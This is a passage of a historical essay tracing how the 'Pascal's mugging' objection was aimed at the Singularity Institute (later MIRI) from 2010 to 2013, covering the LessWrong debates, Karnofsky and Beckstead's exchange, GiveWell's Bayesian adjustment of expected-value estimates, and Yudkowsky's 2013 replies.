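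The LessWrong post rejects this solution. The mugger would use the same magic to supply a small reward or a large one, so what matters is whether he has magic at all. The post also distinguishes Bostrom's puzzle from Yudkowsky's, because a policy of ignoring blackmail would defeat Yudkowsky's threat but not Bostrom's offer of a reward.

In the comments, one reader defended an answer like Baumann's with the example of a card trick. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10^30 chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise he makes. If the mugger promises an easy card trick, the chance that he will perform it is more like 80 per cent, so the probability depends on what he promises. The author replied that a card trick doesn't require magic. Another commenter asked for proof that larger magical effects are less probable in exact proportion to their size, since a simple program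 can have very widespread effects.

Baumann's idea can work, but Pascal has to use it before he answers the mugger's second question. If the mugger will keep any promise, however extravagant, he will keep a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal cannot consistently give the first claim a probability of 10^−16 and the second a lower one. He can lower both after hearing the offer if he thinks liars are more likely than real magicians to make offers like it. That is sensible, but his suspicion may not grow as fast as the reward.

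One reader asked whether cryonics belonged with magic or with speculative investments. Another replied that anyone can promise a hundred quadrillion units of happiness, but a cryonics organisation can offer some evidence that cryonics is scientifically feasible and show that other people trust it, including at least one life insurer. By this reasoning, the evidence for a promise matters more than its size. In 2010, critics of the Singularity Institute began to ask what evidence it could offer.

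### LessWrong in August 2010

Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, raised the question that August in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*. He did not see why he should take Yudkowsky's word, since many things he had believed made sense at the time but turned out to be wrong. He thought a few years of study might help him decide. The post had drawn more than 500 comments by January 2011.

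One reader summed up the problem as "castles in the air". The institute relied on long chains of reasoning that it had not written down formally, and the conclusion of such a chain is established only if every step is right. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 35 per cent chance. At 50 per cent a step, the chance falls to about one in a thousand. This reason for expecting a low probability doesn't depend on the size of the payoff, so Yudkowsky's diagnosis of the lunchtime question doesn't answer it. But it assumes that every step is necessary, and a disaster that could happen in several different ways is more probable than any one chain of events leading to it. A defender of the institute told critics to choose a single point and show where the existing argument failed, instead of raising a handful of small doubts.

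Kruel made the same kind of objection in a longer 2012 post, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*. He listed premises that all had to be true for the institute to be a worthwhile charity and concluded that it was probably a poor choice.

*The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010) was about Yudkowsky's character, especially his confidence, rather than tiny probabilities. Multifoliaterose, who signed comments elsewhere as Jonah S., thought that Yudkowsky seemed to overrate his own importance and that this made the institute look less credible. Multifoliaterose later softened the complaint after a reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had publicly expressed doubts about his own abilities, and in 2014 added a note saying that the criticisms no longer applied.

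A reply to it did come close to the reasoning that the Pascal's mugging charge attacks. The commenter separated claims about the world (for example, that humanity is in danger and that Friendly AI could save it) from the claim that a particular person's work contributes to Friendly AI. The commenter argued that if the claims about the world are true, even a small contribution is very important. That is reasonable if there is good evidence that the work contributes, but without such evidence the same argument would justify almost any project whose supporters can imagine it helping a little.

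On 21 August multifoliaterose published another post, on the institute's transparency and accountability. He took *Astronomical Waste* seriously and thought that reducing existential risk mattered more than aid to poor countries, but he advised donors to save their money until a more credible existential risk charity appeared. At first he also recommended two global health charities over the institute. A commenter objected that, for donors who cared most about the far future, a bad existential risk charity was a reason to look for a better one, not to switch to global health. Multifoliaterose removed the recommendation. Both sides accepted the importance of existential risk and were arguing about one organisation.

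In the same thread, a reader objected to "Pascal's Mugging arguments", using the name of Yudkowsky's puzzle. The reader wrote that anyone who takes very unlikely events seriously has to consider all of them. By some remote chance the institute might save an immense number of lives, but it might also cause an immense number of deaths by persuading researchers to abandon fruitful work. A child saved by a health charity might grow up to make a crucial discovery or help keep the peace. The reader concluded that these possibilities cancel out and that a full calculation supports the ordinary refusal to pay the mugger.

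Commenters had made the same reply to Yudkowsky in 2007, and here too the opposite possibilities need not be equally probable. But donors can investigate a real charity in ways that Pascal cannot investigate a magician. They can look at its research, staff and effect on public opinion to judge whether it is likely to do more good than harm. The reader's argument shows why they need to do this, but it does not show that the expected good and harm cancel out.

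### Karnofsky and Beckstead

The earliest firmly dated use of the phrase against existential risk charities found so far is in a comment from 27 August 2010, though the comment in the transparency thread may be a few days older. The 27 August comment appears below *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had written in June that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he did not consider a donation to the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity to do good.

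A reader named Paul Crowley asked how any charity for people alive today could compete with even a relatively small reduction in existential risk, at least for donors who value total utility. Karnofsky agreed with the statement taken literally, but thought people moved much too quickly from there to the conclusion that existential risk charities were the best to support. He had not heard of any project that he was convinced would improve humanity's chances by a "non-negligible" amount. To count as non-negligible, a benefit had to exceed that of everyday good works and be large enough that supporting the project would not mean "falling prey to Pascal's Mugging". He was also troubled that the arguments seemed to work equally well whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the people involved.

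The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied on 30 August that any one person's chance of making a difference is small in a large joint effort. A single vote in a swing state may have about a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding an American presidential election, but people don't call voting a Pascal's mugging. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives in expectation, counting only people already alive. A 1-in-10-million chance of achieving that reduction would therefore save about seven lives in expectation, which is equivalent to reducing the risk by one in a billion. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly do that much, though he admitted that he couldn't prove it. He also recognized that the comparison with voting was imperfect, because millions of other people vote and very few worked on existential risk.

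Karnofsky answered the next day that he did not object to low probabilities, and that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers. He used "Pascal's mugging" to mean a case in which he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low, because the claim was a story "with no serious empirical grounding". He felt that paying in such a case would be foolish, but that he lacked the mental precision to name a probability low enough to justify refusing.

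This complaint differs from the one Yudkowsky had raised about his AI. Yudkowsky's AI could calculate its probability exactly and would be misled by the result, while Karnofsky had nothing on which to base a calculation. Karnofsky's charge was also about whether the projects would work, not whether AI was dangerous.

Beckstead replied that people can often set a minimum for a probability even when they can't estimate it. He did not know how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he would put the chance at no less than one in a thousand. He thought many existential risks had similar minimums, perhaps one in a thousand or one in a million. If so, even a small reduction in them could be worth paying for.

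Karnofsky then named the institute, saying he could not comfortably put its chance of success above any threshold, not even 10^−(3^^^^3). He said he might give a higher figure only because his brain could not assign so low a probability to a vague hypothesis. He added that anyone confident that the chance was above 0.01 per cent should reach a different conclusion.

Beckstead's arithmetic is a good answer to anyone who objects only to small numbers, but it doesn't supply the evidence Karnofsky wanted. Beckstead's minimums were for the risks, and the existence of a risk doesn't show that a particular charity can reduce it. Karnofsky's position also has a problem, because ignorance doesn't justify an absurdly low probability any more than it justifies a high one. If he believed the probability was 10^−(3^^^^3), no evidence the institute could produce would change his mind. He was refusing to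 rely on the calculation, which is easier to defend than that probability.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who criticised the institute that autumn, was friendlier to it: he was trying to build general AI himself and had enjoyed its conferences. The version of his essay published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, defined the institute's "Scary Idea" as the claim that anyone who succeeded in building advanced AI would be "highly likely" to end the human race by accident. Goertzel accepted that AI might be an existential risk. But the LessWrong post *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* quotes him as saying that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found "a clear logical argument" for the stronger claim.

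Goertzel was attacking the claim that catastrophe was highly likely, so the Pascal's mugging charge does not fit that claim. Some of his LessWrong readers nevertheless moved the discussion towards the charge. Goertzel had said that showing something scary to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. One commenter took this to mean that people should ignore the danger because it was improbable, and complained that he had left out the expected value. That response made the case sound more like Pascal's Wager than the institute's own claim did. If catastrophe is highly likely, the claim's defenders can argue for that directly, and relying on the size of the loss instead may lead readers to suspect that they cannot.

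Another commenter argued, much as Yudkowsky had, that being a wager did not make Pascal's Wager faulty. On 1 November a reader cited *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* in the thread, and on 29 December someone cited it again in a discussion of the institute's $125,000 fundraising challenge.

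## 2011 to 2012: GiveWell and the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky and Beckstead ended their August 2010 exchange without agreeing on what to do about a probability that nobody can estimate. Over the next two years, Karnofsky developed a mathematical argument for his refusal to rely on such probabilities, then wrote a long public criticism of the Singularity Institute. By then, the institute's supporters were comparing it with GiveWell's charities, and a member of its staff had offered a numerical estimate for the comparison.

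### Eight lives per dollar

In a 2009 talk, Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, gave a back-of-the-envelope estimate of the value of work on AI risk, which people remembered as eight lives saved per dollar. "Don't be afraid to write down estimates, even if the unknowns are very large," she told her audience. She reasoned that people have to make decisions anyway, and that others can correct an estimate only if they can see it. She also warned them not to trust their estimates too much.

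Any estimate of this kind needs three inputs: the number of lives at stake, the probability of catastrophe, and the share of the risk that a dollar of research removes. About 6.8 billion people were alive in 2009. If the eight lives are theirs, a dollar has to lower the probability of extinction by about 1.2 in a billion:

8 ÷ 6,800,000,000 ≈ 0.0000000012

If Salamon had counted the 10^23 future people in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, the same reduction would have been worth about 10^14 lives, so the remembered figure probably covers only people alive at the time. That makes it a poor example of an argument that depends on astronomical stakes.

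The price looks doubtful. If the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 680 million lives, and at eight lives per dollar, $85 million would remove the entire risk. That is about 157 times the institute's 2009 budget, which Karnofsky later gave as $541,080, but it is a remarkably small sum for making AI safe. The estimate is less extreme if the first dollars do more good than later ones. Even so, nobody had a record of past successes in AI safety to use in estimating what a dollar would buy.

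Karnofsky had been hearing comparisons like this for some time. In an email exchange with Yudkowsky, published as Karnofsky and Yudkowsky (2014), he wrote an imaginary dialogue between GiveWell and LessWrong to show how the dispute had felt to him in about 2009. In it, GiveWell announces that it has found ways to save lives, and LessWrong, a composite of several people he had talked to, disputes the recommendations. He recalled thinking that many of the institute's fans, though not all, were "pretty unreasonable" about the choice between it and the Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell recommended.

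### The case against taking estimates literally

On 18 August 2011 GiveWell published Karnofsky's post *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. He cross-posted it to LessWrong, where it drew more than 250 comments. He argued against what he called "explicit expected value" decision-making, which means multiplying several rough guesses together, treating the product as the value of a donation, and giving to the charity with the highest figure.

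Two of his three examples had nothing to do with extinction. In one, an advocate of a deworming charity assumed that all the charity's spending on advocacy was wasted, found that the charity still looked excellent, and concluded that nobody needed to investigate the advocacy before recommending the charity. In another, a calculation on a website put donations for foreign aid lobbying at 8 to 22 times as good as donations to VillageReach, a health charity. In the third, donors told him that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because the stakes are so high that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. He described Pascal's mugging as the absurd conclusion of this reasoning.

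One LessWrong reader suggested that he link the third example to a video of Salamon's talk. This was a little unfair to her, because she had made an estimate and invited people to correct it, whereas donors who say that any imaginable probability will do are claiming not to need one. But her estimate was the kind of product of guesses that the post was criticising.

Karnofsky began with informal objections. In one example, a person can certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that the same $1,000 would save two lives if spent on medical research. If he ranked the options by expected value, he would let the child drown and fund the research. Karnofsky also thought that charities would have a reason to hide their results if donors rewarded them for ambitious estimates, and that donors who were sure of an enormous expected value would never find it worthwhile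 to pay for a sceptical investigation. He had more confidence in these intuitions than in the mathematics that followed, and said he would probably keep his objection even if the mathematics were flawed.

The simplest version of the mathematics comes from ratings. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranked beers, dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each equal to the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three 5-star reviews would then score

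(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 ≈ 3.97

and a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score about 4.70. The ten imaginary reviews serve as a prior, and a few real reviews aren't enough to move a beer far from it. Karnofsky admitted that the website had no formal reason for choosing ten, and that its rankings had changed dramatically when it switched from a higher number. Choosing a prior for charities is harder still. It isn't clear whether a deworming charity belongs with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities of every kind, and nobody knows the average value of a donation in any of these groups.

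### X/(X² + 1)

Karnofsky's model for charities assumed that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote up the resulting formula at GiveWell's request. It averages the prior and the estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Variance measures how widely values spread around their average, so a very uncertain estimate gets very little weight.

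Karnofsky applied this to a mugger. Suppose that experience has taught a donor to expect actions to have an average value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then claims that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The prior has a weight of 1 and the estimate has a weight of 1/X². The adjusted value is therefore:

(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = (1/X) ÷ ((X² + 1)/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

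When X is 1, this is 0.5. When X is 10, it is 10/101, or about 0.099, and when X is 1,000, it is about 0.001. Above X = 1, larger claims are worth less after the adjustment.

Karnofsky contrasted this with the usual way of allowing for error, which is to suppose that the whole analysis is 99.99 per cent likely to be worthless and to multiply X by 0.0001. This sounds very cautious, but the two methods give quite different results:

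| Claimed value (X) | After a flat 99.99 per cent discount | After the Bayesian adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | about 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | about 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | about 0.000001 |

A flat discount penalizes modest claims too much and extravagant ones far too little. A mugger can overcome any flat discount by naming a larger number, but under the Bayesian adjustment a larger number weakens his case.

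The formula would drastically reduce the eight-lives estimate. If, for illustration, one standard deviation is a life saved per $1,000, then eight lives per dollar is 8,000 standard deviations above the average. If the estimate's error is just as large, the adjusted value is 0.000125 standard deviations, or one life for every $8 million. The institute would look far worse than a decent health charity, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI or the institute's research.

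That result should arouse some suspicion. The value of preventing extinction is the number of people alive multiplied by a reduction in risk, and only the reduction is in serious doubt. If the world had twice as many people, the estimate X and its error would both double, because the same uncertain reduction would apply to twice as many lives. According to the formula, the adjusted value would then fall by about half. It makes no sense for a project that might save everyone to become less valuable because there are more people to save. A defender can reply that the prior should be wider in a more populous world. That is surely right, but it means the donor has to consider the particular risk and can't simply apply a prior based on everyday good deeds.

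A mugger makes up his number, and there is no independent reason to believe it, so the adjustment fits his claim much better than it fits a danger whose size people can check. Clough and Yudkowsky had disagreed on the same point in 2007, when they argued about very large threats.

### Fat tails

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky knew through the same community, agreed that donors should combine estimates with priors but objected to the shape of the prior. A normal distribution has very thin tails, meaning that it gives extreme values very little probability. With an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it gives a value above 10 a probability of about one in 10^23, and a value above 40 a probability below 10^−349. Before looking at any evidence, a donor with such a prior is practically certain that no action is 40 times as good as one that is one standard deviation above average.

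Shulman thought history had refuted this, since a few projects, such as the eradication of smallpox, did enormously more good than most. The model also allowed for a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. A log-normal prior has a fatter tail, but Shulman argued it still has absurd consequences, such as ruling out in advance that humanity could survive long-term.

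He also said that the posts did not address Pascal's mugging "in any meaningful way". Yudkowsky's puzzle depends on the fat tail that Solomonoff induction gives to enormous payoffs, since making a payoff 2^(10^1000) times as large does not require 10^1000 more bits. A normal prior removes the problem by treating worlds with enormous payoffs as almost impossible, even when their laws are as simple as those of other worlds. Shulman objected that no evidence that a human brain could hold would then persuade someone that he lived in such a world, and that using such a prior without some justification assumes the problem away.

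This is a strong objection to the formula as a solution to the 2007 puzzle. Yudkowsky had asked what procedure an AI should use to calculate its priors, and replacing Solomonoff's rule with a bell curve doesn't explain why the bell curve is right. The leverage penalty, which Yudkowsky discussed in 2013, was an attempt to supply a reason. The objection matters less to a donor, who can reject the bell curve and still agree that rough estimates deserve less trust than careful ones.

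Karnofsky replied that he had not committed himself to a particular distribution, and that neither of them had specified which properties a reasonable prior must have. He thought the log-normal distribution might be a fair approximation, especially because people are so unsure how their actions affect the probability of catastrophe and often have to make "a wild guess" at the probability itself. He also expected many of his conclusions to hold under a different distribution. He said it was "unresolved" whether he had refuted Pascal's mugging.

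Both men also corrected people who exaggerated their views. One supporter of the institute reported Shulman as saying that GiveWell would have opposed funding smallpox eradication. Shulman answered that he had only pointed out a consequence of the example priors, one that Karnofsky himself would reject. The same supporter complained that the adjustment let an evaluator change any result to whatever felt right. Karnofsky said his point was closer to "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" than to ignoring extraordinary claims, and that he had told the institute how it could produce the evidence he wanted. He also told LessWrong readers that he did not object to maximising expected value and was risk-neutral in his own giving.

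Shulman made another point that weakens the case for existential risk charities. If humanity might one day settle space, preventing extinction has far more expected value, but so does anything else that makes extinction even slightly less likely. Vaccinating children in Africa might reduce the risk by making the world a little more stable. He guessed that vaccination could be a billionth as cost-effective as work aimed directly at existential risk, but probably not 10^20 times worse. Donors who count the astronomical stakes when judging one charity therefore have to count them when judging others.

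### Yudkowsky's comment

Yudkowsky left two quick comments below the LessWrong copy of GiveWell's post. The first was about its charts, which showed a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 alongside an estimate of 10, with varying amounts of error. He wrote that the prior and the evidence "can't possibly both be correct at the same time", because any value with real probability under one had almost none under the other. He argued that someone in that position should notice their confusion and look for the mistake rather than multiply the two curves together and accept the compromise.

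He was right about some of the charts. When the error has a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives an adjusted value of 5, which is five standard deviations from both the prior and the estimate. If the model were correct, the chance of seeing an estimate as high as 10 would be less than one in a trillion. It is far more likely that the prior is wrong or that someone made a mistake in the estimate. But the objection doesn't apply to the mugging calculation. There the error's standard deviation is as large as the estimate, so an estimate of 10 is unsurprising, only about one standard deviation from what the model predicts. Another reader defended the charts as artificial examples meant to make the adjustment easy to see.

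In his second comment, which matters more to the history of the charge, Yudkowsky said he had told others at the institute "over and over" to stop using arguments from a "small probability of large impact", and had told supporters of cryonics the same. He thought anyone who could not argue for at least "a medium probability" of a large effect should not make the argument at all. A colleague replied, "I confirm this." Yudkowsky explained that multiplying a small probability by a huge value is an attempt to end a debate, and that listeners may reasonably suspect the speaker expects to lose if it continues.

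This is good evidence that Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, rejected the argument Karnofsky was attacking. It also suggests that people at the institute had been using it, since he had to keep telling them to stop. Michael Vassar, another leading figure there, accused Karnofsky of attacking a straw man. Karnofsky's criticism did misrepresent Yudkowsky's own case, but it fit the donors Karnofsky had met and perhaps some of Vassar's colleagues.

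Yudkowsky still thought the matter was just as urgent. He wrote that smarter-than-human intelligence had a very large probability of an extremely large impact, most of it from AI, and that any sensible plan for the world's philanthropy would include ten million dollars a year for Friendly AI. He denied that any part of his strategy involved multiplying small probabilities by large values.

Wei Dai, who had proposed one of the answers to the original puzzle in 2007, raised a question that this left out. Some people, including him, thought that AI was dangerous but that the institute's chance of success was small, and he asked whether it was rational for them to support it. Another commenter observed that Yudkowsky had given a probability for the impact of AI but none for the success of the institute, even when asked by email or in public. Yudkowsky had defended the probability of catastrophe,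 but on the probability of making the difference he wrote only that he did not think "nothing" could be done.

He told Dai that such people should look for another project with at least a medium chance of helping, such as the Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom's research group at Oxford) or work on human rationality. If they could think of none, doing nothing was still "unacceptable". He said they should then work out which of the people working on the problem seemed most competent, and gamble that something interesting would happen if those people had more money. This is hard to reconcile with his advice not to bother without a medium probability. Dai also felt that doing nothing was unacceptable, but he asked for a theoretical reason, because he was not sure that the reasoning of Pascal's Wager was valid, or that a safe superintelligence was the best wager if it was.

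Yudkowsky's rule is hard to apply to the eight-lives estimate. If a dollar saved eight living people in expectation, the institute's 2009 budget of half a million dollars would have saved four million, which amounts to lowering the probability of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points, or one in 1,600. Few people would call that a medium probability, but it is far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, and saving four million lives would be an extraordinary return on the money. Under a strict reading of the rule, the institute should not make this argument even if someone could prove the estimate correct.

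### "But if there's even a chance …"

GiveWell had normally limited itself to areas such as international aid, but in September 2011 it announced GiveWell Labs, which would consider giving opportunities of any kind. Readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute, and on 11 May 2012 Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute.

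Pascal's mugging takes up three short paragraphs of a very long post. Under the heading "But if there's even a chance …", Karnofsky described supporters who conceded that the institute's arguments might be weak and its staff less capable than one would like, but who thought its goal was so important that even a tiny probability of success made it a good investment. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging and referred readers to his 2011 posts, which explained why. He had seen the objections to those posts and still believed his arguments were valid. He thought the issue was at the core of many differences between supporters of GiveWell's top charities and supporters of the institute.

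He pointed out that his mathematics was not really needed here, because the institute's most prominent people also rejected the "even a chance" argument, and he cited the comments by Yudkowsky and Vassar. So in 2012 he directed the charge at the institute's donors and explicitly excluded its leaders.

His case rested mostly on three objections to the institute's plans. He thought an AI designed to be Friendly would still be extremely dangerous. Even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the theory, he saw a more than 90 per cent chance that activating such an AI would end as badly as activating an unfriendly one. He also argued that the institute had neglected the difference between an "agent", which acts to achieve a goal, and a "tool" like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and shows it to the user. Finally, he thought the idea of Friendly AI was over 90 per cent likely to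 turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless, because the scenario required too many specific things to happen. Kruel, who had made a similar complaint about the number of premises, was among those who read a draft.

The rest of Karnofsky's criticism was about the organisation. He saw few impressive endorsements or achievements, little effort to test its own abilities, and a weak connection between its goals and its staff's daily work. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

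None of these objections depends on a tiny probability. A probability of over 90 per cent that the theory is irrelevant leaves up to 10 per cent that it is relevant. Karnofsky added that if his only objections had been some of the more familiar ones, such as doubts about whether advanced AI was coming soon or would be as powerful as the institute feared, he would have considered the scenario likely enough to deserve investment. He also described reducing the risk of global catastrophe as a promising area for philanthropy, and suggested that donors who cared most about existential risk set money aside in a fund for future grants.

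His most damaging claim was that the institute's work, if it had any effect on the risk of extinction, would increase it, because the institute was encouraging people to build agents when tools were safer. This claim undermines the "even a chance" argument more thoroughly than the formula does. If a donation is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one, higher stakes strengthen the case against donating. Earlier critics had said that opposite possibilities cancel out, without explaining why they should be equally probable. Karnofsky did not need that assumption because he gave a reason to think that harm was more likely than benefit, though this reason depended on his argument about tools.

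He still used the charge, in the three paragraphs, to answer donors who might accept all of his criticisms but think that they only made success less likely, and so keep giving as long as some chance remained. Readers who wanted a reasonable probability of success before they gave could ignore those paragraphs and judge the rest of the post on its merits.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, had read the draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He conceded in the comments that many of the institute's recent improvements were in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. In July he published a full reply defending the institute as an important target for donors who wanted to do the most good. When Karnofsky suggested that some of their disagreements came down to "relatively deep worldview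 differences" connected with Pascal's mugging, Muehlhauser agreed and proposed continuing the discussion under a forthcoming post by Steven Kaas. They put more effort into discussing tools and agents. Muehlhauser said that understanding tool AI and other approaches to safety was part of a Friendly AI researcher's job, so the institute had not committed to building an agent.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

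GiveWell Labs grew into the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker where Karnofsky had far more money to direct. On 6 September 2016, he announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) that he had changed his mind about the risk from advanced AI. He explained his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

There he wrote that he had for some time believed Pascal's mugging to be his main disagreement with most supporters of the institute (now MIRI), even though MIRI had named the problem and "consistently opposed" such arguments. Before 2012, his view had rested more on the absence of experts. He had assumed that an important topic would have qualified experts, that their silence meant they knew of strong counterarguments, and that he was not competent to judge for himself. His best guess in 2012 was that the counterargument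 concerned tools and agents.

Several things undermined that assumption. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI and learned that their colleagues mostly took no interest in AI risk and had no definite reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made much the same case as MIRI had. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it, but it attracted much favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving an AI the right values was a real problem, and the criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him. Nobody in the field seemed to be using his own argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought about the subject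 more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

Progress in AI also changed Karnofsky's view of tools. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get more reward, and according to Open Philanthropy's account, this may make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large networks on data, produces systems whose workings are hard to inspect, whereas Karnofsky had expected programmers to be able to see how an AI reached its conclusions. His change of view directly answers the second objection of 2012 and removes most of his reason for thinking that MIRI's work would make matters worse. He gave no comparable answer to the first objection, that a theory of Friendliness would probably fail when someone relied on it.

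Karnofsky's opinion of the Pascal's mugging argument had not changed, but he now thought that key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute made little if any use of it. He said they generally expected to show that their main scenarios had a fairly high probability, "though this might sometimes mean 'at least 1%' or 'at least 10%'", rather than arguing that an infinitesimal probability was enough even with no reason to think something possible. He credited one conversation in particular with changing his mind, apparently the January 2014 discussion of existential risk with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014). In that discussion he preferred to speak of global catastrophic risks, a wider class that includes disasters short of extinction, and thought it was a mistake to distinguish sharply between the two.

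A 1 per cent probability of a scenario is not tiny, which rebuts the claim that AI risk advocates rely on minute probabilities of catastrophe. But in 2010 Karnofsky had objected to the institute's probability of success, and showing that the danger is real does not address that objection.

The part of his account that comes closest to meeting it is about philanthropy in general. When he and his colleagues studied a hundred claimed successes of past philanthropy, more of them impressed him than he had expected, and many of those came from people who pursued ambitious goals without much feedback. He was also surprised by how often thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham had been right on the basis of simple logical arguments. In the terms of his 2011 model, he had learned that his prior was too narrow. If the standard deviation of the prior is 10 instead of 1, a claim of 10 with an error of 10 has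 an adjusted value of 5 instead of about 0.099.

Better evidence about the danger reduces the error in an estimate, and a better record for speculative projects widens the prior, so either makes the adjustment smaller. This explains how he could change his mind about AI without giving up his earlier reasoning, though he didn't put it this way himself. Neither better evidence nor a better record makes it reasonable to fund a project merely because it could succeed. A good record for philanthropy in general also doesn't establish what MIRI was likely to achieve. His only reason specific to MIRI as an organisation was that it had improved its operations and become more focused.

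Karnofsky wrote that it was far from settled whether the cause was important or whether present preparations would look worthwhile later. He also wrote that the jury was "very much out" on how much organisations in the effective altruism movement had accomplished. (Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.) He still rejected the claim that people who care about future generations cannot rationally give to GiveWell's top charities. He disclosed that he now shared a house with Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy, and thought that his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in changing his views.

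In 2015 Open Philanthropy contributed to a programme of AI safety research grants run by the Future of Life Institute, which organised that year's conference. Open Philanthropy later made grants to MIRI itself, so Karnofsky was now funding a charity whose chance of success he had once been unwilling to put above 10^−(3^^^^3).

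## 2013: Yudkowsky's answers

By early 2013, people often used the name of Yudkowsky's puzzle as an objection to his own charity, which had just been renamed MIRI. He had answered mostly in comment threads until that spring, when he published two full posts on LessWrong. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, from April, is about large dangers whose probability people wrongly call tiny. *Pascal's Muggle*, from 8 May, returns to the AI in his 2007 puzzle and develops a rule for setting its priors. In the May post, Yudkowsky complained that "Pascal's mugging" had come to mean the feeling of being mugged that some people get from any high-stakes appeal, whatever its probability, and said he regretted inventing the term.

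### Fermi's ten per cent

Yudkowsky began the April post with a rule of thumb that people who build their lives on a long shot, such as a one in 10,000 chance of an enormous reward, are nearly sure to fail. At those odds, a gamble that pays a million times the stake has an expected value of a hundred times the stake, but he thought this kind of clever reasoning never worked in real life. He made one exception for people who have underestimated the chance.

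Yudkowsky's example comes from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, wanted Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously, and he enlisted the more prestigious Isidor Rabi to help. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When they asked him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, in which case a chain reaction might follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it, and that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

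Rabi's reply is good and doesn't depend on astronomical stakes. But Yudkowsky did not want readers to conclude that they should multiply low probabilities by large impacts. He thought Fermi's mistake was putting the chance of a chain reaction at only ten per cent. Nobody had yet demonstrated one, but known physics suggested that it should work, and if it had turned out to be impossible, physicists would have learned a new fact about nature. Yudkowsky suspected that Fermi was acting the serious skeptic and had made the number up. If Fermi had foreseen Rabi's reply, he might have said one per cent, one in ten thousand, or any other figure low enough to end the conversation.

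People make a danger look improbable by listing every step it requires and leaving out the other ways it could happen, or by classing whoever warns of it with cranks who think the fate of the world depends on them. If they then multiply the resulting tiny probability by vast stakes, the second error may cancel the first, and they act. If they learn to distrust the multiplication but keep the habits that made the probability tiny, they are half-rational in the title's sense, and they ignore a real danger. Yudkowsky advised giving up both the habits and the multiplication.

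The Fermi story is a fair warning to sceptics, since a made-up low number is no better than a made-up high one, but it is weak evidence about AI. Everyone who hears it knows that chain reactions work, and Yudkowsky did not count the confident predictions that also followed from known science but failed. His other example, Eric Drexler's proposals for molecular nanotechnology, was still unresolved by his own account. Physicists settled Fermi's question in 1939 by measuring the neutrons from uranium, but in 2013 nobody could run a comparable experiment on a superhuman AI.

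Yudkowsky rejected any rule of reasoning that would doom the planet if a real danger came along. This test does not penalize false alarms, so a rule of believing every warning would pass it. He relied on his rule of thumb to limit false alarms. He expected people who took arguments at face value to find dozens of large possibilities with probabilities of about 0.01 per cent, and told them not to panic over each one.

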